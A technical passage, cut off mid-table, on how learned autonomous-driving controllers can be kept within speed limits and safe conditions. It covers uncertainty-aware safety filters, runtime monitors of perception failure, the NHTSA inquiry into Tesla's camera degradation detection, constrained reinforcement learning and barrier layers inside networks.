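A car's camera usually measures the distance to nearby signs more accurately than to distant ones. If the error is 10% of the distance, it is 5 metres at 50 metres but 1 metre at 10 metres. A filter that always allows for 5 metres would slow the car 4 metres too early at the end of its approach. Walia, Black and colleagues (2025) criticise fixed worst-case bounds for this reason in *Belief Space Control of Safety-Critical Systems Under State-Dependent Measurement Noise*. Their filter keeps a running estimate of the state and its uncertainty, and calculates the uncertainty from a camera error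 that grows in proportion to the measurement. They report that in two simple simulations it was safer and less cautious than a version that assumed constant noise.

Such a model helps only if the error follows the expected pattern. Yun and Azizan wanted a margin that also grows when the camera or laser scanner picks up something unfamiliar. They multiplied the uncertainty score described above by the largest ratio in their calibration data, after removing images with unusual scores. In simulation, they trained a small racing car's perception on round obstacles with a radius of up to half a metre, then tested it with squares, triangles and stars up to 2 metres across.

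| Filter, 1,000 runs each with unfamiliar obstacles | Reached the goal | Got stuck | Collided |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary barrier filter | 63.6% | 18.4% | 18.0% |
| Growing margin, score from a single network | 96.1% | 3.9% | 0% |
| Growing margin, score from several networks that may disagree | 33.7% | 66.3% | 0% |

The version with several networks was better at distinguishing unfamiliar obstacles from familiar ones, but it got stuck in two-thirds of the runs. Its score rose so sharply for the unfamiliar ones that the margin left no way through.

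The more successful version avoided collisions even though its bounds were often wrong. The true distance to the obstacle was within its margin only 21% of the time, and the true angle 54%. It was cautious enough for these obstacles, but this doesn't show that it would be for others. Small choices in the calibration also had large effects. When the team kept the images with unusual scores, the margin grew and the share of runs that reached the goal fell from 96% to 28%.

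In another test, a controller steered a simulated four-legged robot with a camera towards a collision with a cube in dense fog. The ordinary filter failed in 97 of 100 runs, but both versions with a growing margin avoided every collision. Yun and Azizan describe these results as empirical assurance and don't claim a proof. They add that the method depends on the score rising whenever the input is unfamiliar.

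A vehicle can also move to where its camera works better. *VISION-SLS* (Leeman, Zhan and colleagues, 2026) presents a complete controller that plans for this, rather than a filter that corrects another controller's commands. A pretrained vision network reduces each image to a few numbers, and the team calibrates how far off those numbers can be in each state. The controller then plans a path together with the corrections it will make as new images arrive. For every future moment, it adds up the possible remaining effects of all earlier errors and keeps the planned path at least that far inside the limits.

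Because the error bound depends on the vehicle's state, the planner can choose a slightly longer path with a better view. For example, a car might move towards the centre of the street to see past the van. Leeman and colleagues tested the method on a simulated car and a simulated drone with images of at least 512 by 512 pixels, and on a small wheeled robot with a real camera. They also controlled a simulated humanoid during a backflip, using partial measurements of its state instead of images. They report that the wheeled robot was safe more often with their method than with the others they tested. The guarantee holds only while the errors stay within bounds they calibrated by experiment.

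Engineers can also place a barrier layer inside the network and train the two together, but it needs the same error bound.

### When the detected limit itself is wrong

These methods suit small numerical errors, such as a few metres in position or a few degrees in heading. Misreading a 30 sign as 50 is a classification error. The barrier function for the approach to a zone, *h* = *d*² + 2*bs* − *v*², uses the detected limit *d* rather than the limit in force. If *d* is 50 in a 30 zone, a car doing 45 has a positive *h*, and the filter lets it speed up.

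If an engineer treated the speed limit as another uncertain number and allowed for an error of 20 km/h, the car would drive at 30 km/h on every 50 km/h street, at 10 in every 30 zone and not at all in a 20 zone. A better camera can reduce a distance error from 10 metres to 5, but it wouldn't reduce this margin much, because the car would misread signs less often but still be wrong by 20 km/h when it did.

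Calibrated sets are more useful here because they can contain categories as well as distances. If a speed limit sign is blurred in the camera image, conformal prediction might return both 30 and 50, and the filter could enforce 30. Dean and colleagues assume that a perfect observer could recover the true state from the sensor data, but no observer could do that at the van.

Zheng, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *CRA*, call classical safety filters "semantically blind" because they consider where an obstacle is but not what it is. Their filter uses a camera and a laser scanner to estimate how heavy, fast or hot an object is, and keeps a robot further away from more dangerous objects. They demonstrated it in a simulated restaurant. The filter's response depends on what the robot has recognised, so a recognition error can also change the safety margin.

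## Recognising that perception has failed or the approved conditions have ended

A safety filter that allows for an error of 5 metres protects a car only where that bound holds, for example in daylight without fog. If fog comes down halfway through a trip, the filter will go on allowing for 5 metres unless a runtime monitor detects the fog. *A Mapping of Assurance Techniques for Learning Enabled Autonomous Systems* (2023) describes runtime monitoring as observing a system while it operates and determining whether it satisfies a set of specifications. When the specifications are a set of approved driving conditions, observing the current conditions is often harder than checking them against the approved ones.

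### What the operational design domain includes

An operational design domain (ODD) can specify weather, place, time of day, and traffic or road features that must be present or absent. For example, an ODD might cover daytime driving at up to 120 km/h on Belgian motorways with a central barrier, no roadworks and at least 160 metres of visibility. Each ODD applies to one function of the car, so a parking function in the same car would have a different one. The car can leave its ODD by moving, for example by taking an exit onto a country road, or because conditions change around it.

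A car can use a map to check the area, the type of road and the barrier, subject to the same position errors as a geofence, and a clock to check the time of day. The map can also show a change in advance. If it shows that the motorway ends in 2 kilometres, a car travelling at 120 km/h has one minute to prepare.

Fog, glare and new roadworks aren't on the map, so the car has to sense them, and for fog it first needs a measurable definition. The 160 metres in the example is about the distance a car doing 120 km/h needs to stop, with 139 metres for braking at 4 m/s² and 17 metres for a half-second delay. With 80 metres of visibility, the car could still stop within the distance it can see if it slowed to 84 km/h. An ODD that ties speed to visibility would therefore let the car slow down in light fog and keep driving.

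Maps and sensors are little help in recognising unfamiliar scenes, such as a lorry carrying a stack of speed-limit signs that face the traffic behind. Engineers would like to restrict the controller to scenes similar to its training data, but no instrument measures that similarity directly.

### Why the monitor fails when the controller does

Many of a controller's mistakes occur because its camera images lack something it needs or show something misleading. A monitor that looks for fog in the same images relies on the same flawed evidence, so it is more likely than usual to be wrong when the controller is wrong, which is when the monitor is needed.

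Suppose perception misses one vehicle in 1,000, and the monitor fails to flag one poor image in ten. If the two errors were independent, the car would miss one vehicle in 10,000 without any alarm. But suppose perception usually misses vehicles in a kind of glare that the monitor also fails to recognise, so that the monitor raises no alarm for eight of every ten missed vehicles. The car would then miss 8 vehicles in 10,000 without an alarm, although neither component's own error rate has risen.

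Monitoring can be easier than perception. In thick, even fog, a monitor can notice that the image is grey and has few sharp edges without having to find the lorry. The same check is unlikely to catch a patch of glare that covers only the lorry, because the rest of the image stays sharp. If a van covers a sign completely, the most a monitor can notice is that the van blocks the view of the pavement.

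A monitor that reads the output of perception instead of the image is less able to detect that perception has failed. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026) points out that a monitor is valid only if the software correctly translates physical and neural states into the symbols the monitor checks. For example, if the rule is "keep at least 40 metres from every vehicle ahead" and perception misses the only vehicle ahead, a lorry, then the list of vehicles is empty and the monitor finds the rule satisfied, however close the lorry is.

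### Checking the camera against other evidence

The most direct remedy is to add a sensor that fails for different reasons. Radar sends out radio waves and times the echoes, so it is unaffected by low sun and only slightly affected by fog. If the radar reports an object 60 metres ahead and the camera reports an empty lane, at least one of them is wrong. The error may be the radar's, because it also picks up echoes from bridges and metal plates in the road. Radar can't read the number on a sign, so it can't reveal a misread speed limit. A laser scanner can help find signs, but it uses light, so fog impairs both it and the camera.

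Some independent evidence needs no extra sensor. Software can calculate from the date, time, position and heading whether the sun is low and straight ahead, and so predict glare before it appears in the image. It would need a weather report to determine whether clouds are blocking the sun.

A controller can use a map to check how well its camera is working. If the camera normally detects mapped signs at 150 metres but detected the last five only at 40, fog or a dirty lens is a likely cause. The check also catches a bad position estimate, because the signs would then appear in the wrong places. It works only where the map has signs or other landmarks, and it cannot reveal unmapped obstacles such as a stationary lorry. If the council has removed a sign, the check gives a false alarm.

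Checking perception for consistency over time catches errors that come and go. A vehicle that was 50 metres ahead can't vanish in a tenth of a second, and a speed limit shouldn't rise from 30 to 50 in the middle of a street with no new sign, as it did on Tesla's display in Brussels. A designer could make the car keep the lower limit until it finds a reason for the change. But these checks miss errors that stay the same, such as reading the 80 sticker on a lorry ahead as a speed limit, and vehicles that perception never detected.

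Novelty detection flags unfamiliar scenes. One method compares the internal numbers that a network computes for a new image with those for its training images, and raises an alarm if none are close. Another runs several separately trained networks, whose outputs tend to agree on familiar images and differ on strange ones. Neither method would catch the hidden sign, because a street with a parked van looks ordinary. Both may also raise alarms for harmless novelties, such as a carnival float in a side street. A car that responds too strongly to alarms can get stuck, as happened in most of Yun and Azizan's runs with several networks.

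### Learning a monitor from the controller's failures

Unfamiliarity is only a rough guide to danger, because a controller may handle an unfamiliar scene well and still fail in a common one. In *Learning Monitorable Operational Design Domains for Assured Autonomy* (2022), Hazem Torfah, Sanjit Seshia and co-authors proposed learning a monitor from the controller's own failures. The monitor uses a sequence of observations to predict whether the system is about to leave its operational design domain, which they define as the conditions in which using the learned component does not endanger the system. The method treats the controller as a black box, so it needs no access to the network's weights. They evaluated it on a case study from automated driving.

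For a car that keeps to its lane by camera, the method could work like this:

1. The engineers define failure, for example as drifting more than half a metre from the middle of the lane.
2. They run the controller through thousands of simulated drives with different weather, sun angles and bends.
3. For each moment, they record what a real car could observe and whether the controller failed in the next few seconds.
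4. They train a simple classifier, such as a decision tree, to predict failure from those observations. It might learn to raise an alarm when the rain sensor reports heavy rain and the map shows a sharp bend.
5. They search for new drives in which the monitor is wrong, add them to the training data and train it again.
6. They test the finished monitor on fresh drives.

In the third step, engineers can avoid some of the shared-cause problem through their choice of inputs for such a monitor. The exact fog density is available in the simulator but not in the car, so the monitor has to use something the car can measure. If the engineers choose a rain sensor, a clock and a map instead of the camera image, glare can't disrupt the controller and the monitor together. However, the monitor will be coarser, because a rain sensor can't detect which part of the image is blurred.

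If the monitor correctly predicts all of 300 fresh, independent failures in the final test, its true miss rate is probably below 1%, since a monitor that missed 1% would pass only about 5% of the time (0.99³⁰⁰). This estimate applies only to failures in the simulator. If the simulated glare is too mild, the monitor may never have been exposed to glare strong enough to hide a lorry.

A learned monitor predicts only whether the controller can handle the current conditions, so the car needs a separate check for each condition in the written ODD. If a regulator has ruled out driving in fog, the car must stop driving itself when it meets fog, even if the monitor correctly predicts that the car would stay in its lane.

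### Why most alarms can be false

Even a good monitor can give mostly false alarms if the conditions it looks for are rare. Suppose a car's cameras are unfit for driving in one minute out of 1,000. In 100,000 minutes, or about four and a half years of driving an hour a day, there are 100 bad minutes. Suppose also that the monitor catches 95% of the bad minutes and raises a false alarm in 1% of the others. It then gives 95 true alarms and 999 false ones, so 91% of its alarms are false.

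If the designer raises the alarm threshold, the monitor gives fewer false alarms but misses more bad minutes. The table shows three invented settings of one monitor.

| Threshold | Bad minutes caught | Bad minutes missed | False alarms | Share of alarms that are true |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 95 | 5 | 999 | 9% |
| Medium | 85 | 15 | 300 | 22% |
| High | 70 | 30 | 100 | 41% |

At the low threshold, a driver gets about four false alarms a week and will probably learn to ignore them. The high threshold reduces this to one every two or three weeks, but the monitor misses six times as many bad minutes. The best setting depends on what the alarm does. A needless yellow light does little harm, but a needless stop on a motorway could cause a crash.

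Independent evidence improves this trade-off. If a weather report indicates that fog is likely, so that one minute in ten is bad instead of one in 1,000, 91% of the same monitor's alarms at its low threshold are correct. The car could therefore use a low threshold when fog is forecast and a high one on a clear afternoon.

### The US inquiry into Tesla's cameras

Manufacturers rarely publish real miss rates and false-alarm rates. NHTSA is now demanding them from Tesla in an inquiry that it opened on 17 October 2024 over four crashes. In one of these, a Tesla struck and killed a pedestrian, according to *Feds Question Using Tesla FSD in Fog or Sun Glare*. The inquiry initially covered an estimated 2.4 million cars. NHTSA's *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2024) describes the suspected problem as a failure "to react appropriately" to reduced visibility.

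On 18 March 2026 the agency upgraded the inquiry to an engineering analysis, a more detailed stage of a defect investigation, and extended it to an estimated 3,203,754 cars. The inquiry had focused on the car's driving, but the new opening document, NHTSA's *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026), alleges that Tesla's "degradation detection system" fails to detect when the cameras have a poor view and to warn the driver appropriately.

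Tesla developed this monitor in mid-2021, when it began to drop radar and use cameras alone. At the same time, it came to depend on software to detect camera failures.

By March 2026 NHTSA had identified nine crashes, one fatal. In the crashes it had reviewed, the system either did not detect common conditions that impaired the cameras or gave no alert until immediately before the crash. Tesla's responses revealed further crashes in similar surroundings. NHTSA found that in each of these further crashes the car had also lost track of a vehicle ahead or never detected it. Perception and the monitor had failed together, as the shared-cause argument predicts. Checking detections over time might have caught the vehicles that the car lost track of, but not those it never detected.

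The fatal crash happened on 28 November 2023. Tesla reported it to the agency on 27 June 2024 and began developing an update to the monitor the next day. According to Tesla's analysis, the update, if installed, "may have affected" three of the nine crashes and would not have affected the other six. Even in those three, an earlier alert would not necessarily have prevented the crash.

Nobody can tell from the nine crashes how often the monitor fails, because NHTSA collected only crashes, not the occasions when the monitor warned a driver in time. NHTSA also believes crashes may have been under-reported, because Tesla told the agency that gaps in its data and labelling had prevented it from identifying them uniformly. The agency is also analysing six more recent incidents.

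Tesla has also said that a new "direct photon-counting" capability eliminates the effect of glare on its cameras. If so, it would remove one cause of the failures, but it would probably help less with fog and dust, which scatter light before it reaches the lens.

NHTSA's *Information Request ID EA26002-01* (2026), a letter dated 2 July, contains 24 numbered requests to Tesla. In one, NHTSA asks which visibility conditions the system can't recognise, and how much time passes between an obstruction coming into view, the system recognising it and the alert. In another, it asks for counts of correct detections, misses and false alarms for two versions of the monitor, and their thresholds. In a third, it asks what Tesla has changed since April 2023 to reduce false detections and needless braking, and whether the changes led to more misses.

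NHTSA also wants to know why a 2024 update changed the "FSD Degraded" alert from red to yellow and removed its chime. Tesla may have made the alert quieter because of frequent false alarms, or for other reasons. The agency also asks about an internal Tesla document titled "Radar Saves Us", which it considers particularly relevant to the limits of relying on cameras alone.

The letter also lists public statements by Tesla and includes a question about their accuracy. In one, the company wrote that its system "isn't limited to select highways or specific conditions", and in another that it can drive in whiteout conditions. If the ODD has no weather limits, fog never takes the car outside it, and the monitor has no written weather limit to check. The driver then depends entirely on the software to detect when its own perception is failing.

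Tesla's answers were due on 12 August. NHTSA's *Memo Granting IR Response Extension Request for EA26002-01* (2026) extended the deadline to 23 September for eight of the requests, including those on needless braking and the radar document. The answer on the monitor's misses and false alarms was still due in August. In October, Digital Trends' *Five years, 2 million recalls, still hitting police cars* (2026) described the inquiry as still under way, and its timeline shows no resulting recall.

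### What happens after an alarm

In a car with a supervising driver, the usual response is a warning. At 100 km/h, a driver who takes 1.5 seconds to react and then brakes hard, at 8 m/s², needs 90 metres to stop. However accurate the warning is, the driver can stop in time only if it comes at least 3.2 seconds before the car would reach a stationary obstacle.

The driver must also be awake. On 13 October 2026 a Tesla drove into a closed section of a Californian freeway and seriously injured two police officers in a parked patrol car. The driver reportedly said that he had been asleep with Full Self-Driving engaged, though investigators have not confirmed that it was active. Tesla monitors drivers with a cabin camera, but Digital Trends reports that, according to Tesla's manual, this monitoring doesn't activate in poor light or when sunglasses hide the driver's eyes. Low sun can blind the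 forward cameras and also disable driver monitoring, because drivers put on sunglasses.

At SAE level 3, the driver may look away from the road, so when the system asks them to take over, it must keep driving while they prepare. Suppose it gives them ten seconds. It can ask well before the end of a motorway, but if it first recognises a fog bank from 150 metres away at 120 km/h, it will enter the fog after 4.5 seconds and may have to drive in it for another 5.5. A careful designer would therefore set the operational design domain (ODD) somewhat narrower than the conditions the system can handle.

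If nobody takes over, or nobody is on board to do so, the system has to reach a minimal risk condition, which SAE J3016 defines as a stable, stopped state that reduces the risk of a crash when the car can't or shouldn't continue its trip. Stopping in the lane relies least on the cameras, but in fog another vehicle may hit the car from behind. The hard shoulder is safer, but to reach it the car needs its cameras, which have just failed, to detect the lane markings and any vehicle already parked there.

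One solution is to plan the stop while the view is still clear. The car continually updates a path that ends within the stretch of road it has already seen, and if the cameras fail, it follows that path by counting wheel turns. Braking at 4 m/s², the car needs 24 metres and 3.5 seconds to stop from 50 km/h. From 120 km/h it needs 139 metres and more than eight seconds, during which another vehicle could move into the path.

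Stopping can also break a limit. A car that isn't allowed to drive in fog might stop on a motorway or a level crossing, where stopping is prohibited. Traffic laws often make exceptions for emergencies, but a court might not accept fog as one if the manufacturer knew the car couldn't drive in it. The designer therefore has to decide in advance which rule takes priority in each kind of place. On a level crossing, the car should drive the last few metres to clear the tracks even if its camera images are poor, because stopping there could be far more dangerous.

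A drone may have no stable state to stop in. The landing software that Torens and colleagues studied looks for people on the ground. If the drone's camera fails at 40 metres, it can hover only until its battery runs low, and then it has to land without knowing whether anyone is underneath.

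## Building limits into a learned controller

A safety filter corrects a command after the learned controller has chosen it. Engineers can also change the controller's inputs, its training or the last step that produces its output, so that it chooses lawful speeds in the first place. Most of these changes make speeding rarer but don't guarantee that it won't happen on a particular drive.

### What imitation teaches about speed

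*Plan-R1* (Tang, Kan and colleagues, 2025) found speeding in more than 10% of the training scenes in nuPlan, a collection of about 1,300 hours of human driving in four cities. In one scene where the human driver broke the limit, two planners trained only on recordings of human driving broke it too. One scene can't show how often planners copy speeding, but training by imitation rewards them for doing so.

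Deleting the speeding scenes would not be enough, because a recorded path doesn't show why the driver chose that speed. A driver who slows to 30 km/h may be obeying a sign, following a queue or taking a bend. *RedLight-VLA* (2026) points out that the path alone also doesn't identify the traffic light or stop line that made an action correct. Its method reserves a few slots inside the network and trains them to hold the state of the light and the stop line. The path planner uses the same internal information. A similar slot could hold the speed limit. But the training labels come from perception software, so errors in the labels carry over to the slot, and a correct value in the slot doesn't guarantee that the planned path will comply with it.

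The driver may also have known something that the network's inputs don't contain, a difference that *IGDrivSim* (2024) calls the imitation gap. It restricted what a simulated car could observe and found that the car struggled to learn good behaviour from human examples alone. Suppose a network's inputs don't distinguish 30 km/h streets from equally common 50 km/h streets, and every driver in its training data drives at the limit. The network will minimise its squared error by driving at 40 km/h on both, which breaks the limit on the 30 km/h streets.

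A good average can hide failures of this kind. In *Competent Autonomous Driving Through Fine-Tuning Vision–Language–Action Models with Symbolic Traffic Rules*, Dagda, Asodia and colleagues (2026) used recordings from a simulated driver to train a network that turns an image and a text description into throttle and steering. They checked its choices against three rules from the UK Highway Code, and it passed 92.9% of the checks. However, it kept to a safe speed on icy roads in only 43.6% of cases, and it never slowed down when it had to give way to pedestrians. They blame the icy-road failures on the recordings, in which the simulated driver did not always follow the rules.

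### Giving the controller the limit as an input

The most direct remedy is to give the network the detected limit as a number, alongside the images. The result is a limit-conditioned policy (a policy is the learned mapping from observations to actions). *Tackling Real-World Autonomous Driving using Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2022) reports that a real car with a learned policy kept to limits of about 14, 18 and 30 km/h, which came from a detailed map.

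*TrafficSignBench* (Smirnova, Zinkovich and colleagues, 2026) measured how much difference the input makes, using simulated drives on real Moscow street layouts, each centred on one traffic sign. A planner succeeds if it obeys the sign and reaches its destination. PlanT-2, a planner trained by imitation, succeeded in 29.8% of the scenarios with speed signs, partly by luck, because it had no access to the signs.

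The team then gave PlanT-2 the signs as an input, along with a memory slot for the active sign and its number, and trained it further on drives that obeyed the rules. Its success rate rose to 96.2%. To test whether the signs caused the improvement, the team replayed 80 of the speed scenarios but hid what each sign was, and success fell from 96.3% to 17.5%. The simulator supplied the signs directly, so these figures don't account for camera errors.

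The input helps only if the training examples are consistent with it. A network that receives "50" will still learn to drive at 57 if the drivers in its training data did. Smirnova and colleagues avoided this by generating their own examples. They ran eight planners with hard rules on their actions and kept only the drives that reached the destination without breaking a rule. They also set the target speed to the lowest speed in the next four seconds of the example, so the network would learn to slow down before the sign.

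Even a well-trained network may ignore the speed-limit input in a situation that was rare in training, such as a 30 limit for roadworks on a motorway. An engineer can check for this by replaying one scene with the input set to 30, 50 and 70 and comparing the resulting speeds. This is a good test, but it covers only the scenes the engineer tries.

### Penalties in the reward

In reinforcement learning, the network tries out actions, usually in a simulator, and training makes high-scoring actions more likely. Engineers can subtract points for speeding, but the size of the penalty determines how much speeding is worthwhile.

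A planner can score higher on the nuPlan benchmark by giving up some compliance with the speed limit for an equal gain in progress. A collision sets the score to zero, but speed-limit compliance only enters a weighted average (*CaRL*, 2025). According to *PC-Diffuser* (2026), the weights are 5 for keeping a safe time to collision, 5 for progress, 4 for the speed limit and 2 for comfort. A planner that scores zero for the speed limit but is otherwise perfect gets 12/16, or 75 points out of 100. Losing 20 points of compliance to gain 20 points of progress raises the total by 1.25 points. The benchmark also takes the speed limit from the map entry for the car's current lane (*Sequence of Expert*, 2025), so it can't reveal an error in that entry.

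Tang and colleagues used a reward of this form to retrain a planner that had first learned by imitation. The table gives average simulation scores out of 100, not the percentage of drives without a violation.

| Training | Speed-limit score | Collision score |
|---|---|---|
| Imitation only | 96.57 | 94.83 |
| Followed by the standard method | 99.65 | 93.87 |
| Followed by the adjusted method | 99.45 | 97.32 |

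The standard method made the planner better at keeping to the speed limit but worse at avoiding collisions. It samples a group of paths for each scene, subtracts the group's average reward from each path's reward, and divides the result by the spread of rewards in the group. Suppose two paths in one scene earn 0.90 and 0.92 because one is slightly smoother, while two paths in another earn 0 and 0.90 because one hits a car. After the division, the better path counts as +1 and the worse as −1 in both scenes, so the network learns as much from the difference in comfort as from the crash. Nearly 80% of the groups contained no safety violation, so small differences like the one in the first scene dominated. Tang and colleagues' adjusted method divides every group by the same constant, so the crash still counts for much more than the difference in comfort.

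Dagda and colleagues also added a second stage of training, in which each applicable rule gave +1 if the action satisfied it and −1 if it didn't. They averaged these values and subtracted a penalty for departing from the recorded driver's action. With the best of three training methods, the overall pass rate rose from 92.9% to 97.6%, and the icy-road and give-way failures disappeared. The pass rate for keeping a safe distance from the vehicle ahead rose by only a few percentage points.

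This reward treats driving 1 km/h too fast the same as driving 30 km/h too fast, so it does not train the network to prefer the smaller violation. The system also relies on a second network to describe the scene. If that network misses ice, the reward will be based on a wrong description, and the same checker grades the final test. The test used about 3,600 recorded images, and the controller never drove the simulated car, so its errors could not build up.

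### Constrained reinforcement learning

Constrained reinforcement learning replaces the penalty with an explicit allowance. The engineer states how much violation is acceptable, and training looks for the best policy within it:

maximise *J*_R(θ) subject to *J*_C(θ) ≤ *C*.

Here θ stands for the network's weights and *J*_R(θ) for the average reward. *J*_C(θ) is the average cost, for example the average number of km/h over the limit, counting zero whenever the car complies. *C* is the allowance. The usual method turns this into a single expression, the Lagrangian:

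ℒ(θ, μ) = *J*_R(θ) − μ(*J*_C(θ) − *C*), with μ ≥ 0.

The multiplier μ is a penalty that training sets automatically. Training alternates between changing θ to raise ℒ and updating μ by the rule

μ ← max(0, μ + η(*J*_C(θ) − *C*)),

where η is a small step size. Suppose *C* is 0.5 km/h, μ is 2 and η is 0.1. If the current policy averages 4.5 km/h over the limit, μ rises to 2.4 and speeding becomes more expensive. If a later policy averages 0.2, μ falls by 0.03.

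The engineer no longer has to guess a weight, but the constraint applies only to an average. All of the following policies meet an allowance of 0.5 km/h over 1,000 drives of half an hour each:

| Behaviour | Average excess (km/h) | Average squared excess |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 km/h over the limit all the time | 0.5 | 0.25 |
| 10 km/h over for 5% of the time | 0.5 | 5 |
| 50 km/h over throughout 10 of the 1,000 drives | 0.5 | 25 |

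The third policy drives at 80 km/h in a 30 km/h zone on one drive in a hundred and complies on the other 99. Counting the time spent over the limit instead of the excess speed can be even worse. If the engineer allows violations 1% of the time, 31 and 80 km/h count the same, so a speeding car gains nothing by slowing down unless it slows to the limit.

The last column shows that squaring the excess penalizes large violations much more heavily. Another option is to constrain the average of the worst 1% of drives, which would be 50 km/h for the third policy. An allowance of zero would in theory rule out speeding, because the excess is never negative and can average zero only if it is always zero. But training estimates the average from a limited number of drives, which may include none of the rare ones with speeding. Once the network is in the car, μ is no longer used, and nothing on board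 checks the constraint.

### Losses built from temporal logic

The robustness value from signal temporal logic measures by how much a drive satisfies or breaks a rule, and it can serve as a training loss. For a speed limit, the network produces a path, software subtracts the speed from the limit at each moment, and training raises the smallest difference.

A plain minimum depends on only one moment, so training would correct that moment and learn nothing from the others. Engineers therefore often replace it with a smooth version:

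ρ̃ = −(1/*k*) ln Σ exp(−*k* *z*_t).

Here *z*_t is the margin at time *t*, and a larger *k* brings the result closer to the true minimum. The car that crossed into a 30 zone slightly too fast had margins of 0, 4, 11, −2, 1 and 2 km/h. With *k* = 1, the smooth minimum is −2.19 instead of −2. About 83% of the correction goes to the moment when the car was 2 km/h over the limit, and 11% to the start, when it was exactly at the limit. Because the car can't lose speed instantly, the correction has to pass back through a model of the vehicle to the earlier braking commands, so the network learns to brake sooner.

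This penalty is more informative than a reward of +1 or −1 because it grows with the size of the violation. But it is still only one term added to the imitation loss, and it has no effect once training ends. Computing it also requires knowing the limit in force for every training example, which usually means relying on a map.

There is little reason to learn the formula for a speed limit from good driving too, since the law already supplies the rule and learning it carries risks. *A Framework for Learning Scoring Rules in Autonomous Driving Planning Systems* (2025) warns that a program trained this way can learn a formula such as "P or not P", which every drive satisfies. It may also learn that a car must stay in its lane *or* keep a safe distance, when it should do both. The framework discourages such errors by favouring "and" over "or".

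### Barrier layers inside the network

Wei Xiao, Ramin Hasani and colleagues introduced BarrierNet in 2021, which builds the barrier condition into the last layer of the network. The earlier layers compute a proposed command, and the last layer solves the same kind of quadratic program as an external safety filter. The program's solution usually changes smoothly with its inputs, so training can pass corrections back to the earlier layers, which can learn to work with the barrier. An external filter instead overrides a controller that may have been trained without it.

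The network can also adjust how early the barrier intervenes by setting the constant γ in the barrier condition. A higher γ means later and more abrupt braking. BarrierNet could learn a low γ for a slippery street and a higher one for a dry street, whereas a fixed γ has to suit every situation.

This layer acts on every command during the drive, unlike a penalty. If the vehicle model, the detected limit and the state estimate are correct, and the program always has a solution, the car will comply with the limit no matter how the network was trained.

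If the same network also produces the state estimate, training it to imitate drivers can distort that estimate. Suppose the training drivers often enter 30 km/h zones at 50 km/h. The network could learn to imitate them despite the barrier by overestimating the distance to the zone. If it estimates 60 metres when the true distance is 40, the barrier with γ at 0.5 allows slight acceleration instead of requiring braking. Engineers can prevent this by training the distance estimate separately and not letting the imitation loss change it.

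### Generating several paths and rejecting some

A controller can also propose several plans, with a separate check to reject the unlawful ones. *TreeIRL* (2025) combines tree search, which explores possible sequences of actions, with a scoring function learned from human driving. Designs like this should apply the legal check before scoring, because a speeding path may look more human than a lawful one.

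Aghajanzadeh, Schwarzfischer and colleagues (2026), in *Closed-Loop Aware Planning via Imitation-Free Speed Scoring for End-to-End Autonomous Driving*, apply the idea to speed alone. Their network learns the path by imitation, but for speed it scores candidates on collision risk and on the ability to stop at red lights and stop signs. The stopping scores are based on the braking each speed would require, *v*²/2*s*, where *v* is the speed and *s* is the distance to the line. Twenty metres before a red light, a car travelling at 50 km/h would have to brake at 4.8 m/s², while one at 30 km/h would need only 1.7 m/s². The system discards any speed that scores poorly on any test and picks the remaining one closest to a requested speed, which an operator can change without retraining the network.

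The team replaced the planning part of three existing systems with this design and tested them on 48 simulated routes. With the strongest of the three, TFv6, the score for following the requested speed rose from 69.6 to 82.5, but the share of routes completed successfully fell from 58% to 50%. A competing system trained to take the requested speed as an input scored 69.2, about the same as the original TFv6, which couldn't receive requests. A car can therefore score about 70 by coincidence, so a score of 82.5 does not mean that it complied 82.5% of the time.

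The score also measures how close the car's speed is to the requested speed, whether above or below it. For a legal limit, the system should instead discard every speed above the limit and choose among the rest. This change is small, but the reported results don't cover it.

The same benchmark's general driving score wouldn't fill the gap. According to *Do Open-Loop Metrics Predict Closed-Loop Driving?* (2026), the score multiplies the completed share of the route by a factor for each offence. The paper's examples don't include speeding; they are 0.5 for hitting a pedestrian, 0.6 for hitting a vehicle, and 0.7 for running a red light or driving too slowly.

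If the check is exact and the car follows the chosen plan, rejecting unlawful plans keeps the car within the detected limit. But the check may reject every plan. If a network trained on speeding drivers produces lawful plans only 10% of the time, ten independent proposals will all be unlawful in 35% of cases (0.9¹⁰). Aghajanzadeh and colleagues' system brakes to a stop when no speed passes the check, which is reasonable in town but dangerous on a motorway.

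Choosing the least bad plan keeps the controller from getting stuck, but no longer guarantees that it stays within its limits. Scarbro and colleagues point out that earlier shields compared each action with the safest one available, which may itself be entirely unsafe. Speed limits are easier to meet because the software can keep the same path and slow down.

### A rule-based stack beside the learned one

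Some manufacturers use a complete second driving system, or stack, instead of a single check. NVIDIA says that in its DRIVE AV software for the Mercedes-Benz CLA, a learned end-to-end model does most of the driving while a classical stack runs in parallel as a backup and guardrail. When NVIDIA presented the design in January 2026, its chief executive, Jensen Huang, said that an evaluator lets the learned model drive where its confidence in the model is high and otherwise falls back on the classical stack.

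This design resembles the Simplex architecture, except that the backup can drive the whole route instead of only braking. To enforce speed limits, the evaluator that triggers the switch would have to compare each planned speed with the limit as well as judge the network's confidence. A network may be fully confident while driving at 44 km/h in a 30 km/h zone, because thousands of drivers in its training data did the same. If both stacks use the same detected limit and it is wrong, both will follow the wrong limit.

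Switching between stacks can also create problems. If the learned stack has begun to pass an obstacle on the left and the classical stack would pass on the right, switching halfway may be worse than staying with either. A simpler way to limit speed is to let the learned stack control the path and use the classical stack to set a maximum speed.

### Tesla's claim that its network is incompatible with rules

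In its dossier for European regulators, Tesla writes that its driving path comes from "continuous probabilistic optimization, making it incompatible with traditional rules-based, deterministic regulations". It lists this among the reasons Full Self-Driving (Supervised) can't meet UN Regulation 171.

A network that has learned to drive by imitating people doesn't apply explicit rules such as "if the limit is 30, drive at most 30". Tesla describes its system's handling of traffic rules as an emergent property of the learning. A thousand lawful drives therefore don't prove that the next will be lawful. Rules that prescribe how the system must reach a decision, or exactly when it may begin a manoeuvre, may be ill-suited to such a network.

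It doesn't follow that nobody can cap its speed. Let *v*_net be the speed the network asks for and *v*_max the highest speed it may drive. The rest of the car can use

*v*_set = min(*v*_net, *v*_max).

If the network outputs a *v*_net of 44 and the maximum is 30, the result is 30. This deterministic rule works the same way however *v*_net is produced. The car also has to brake before it reaches a lower speed limit, which the barrier condition can handle.

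Smirnova and colleagues tested something close to this. They retrained PlanT-2, and in a separate version they left the original network unchanged and imposed explicit rules on its actions near each sign. The table gives the percentage of scenarios in which each version obeyed the sign and reached its destination.

| Version of PlanT-2 | Speed | Priority | Obstacles | Routing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
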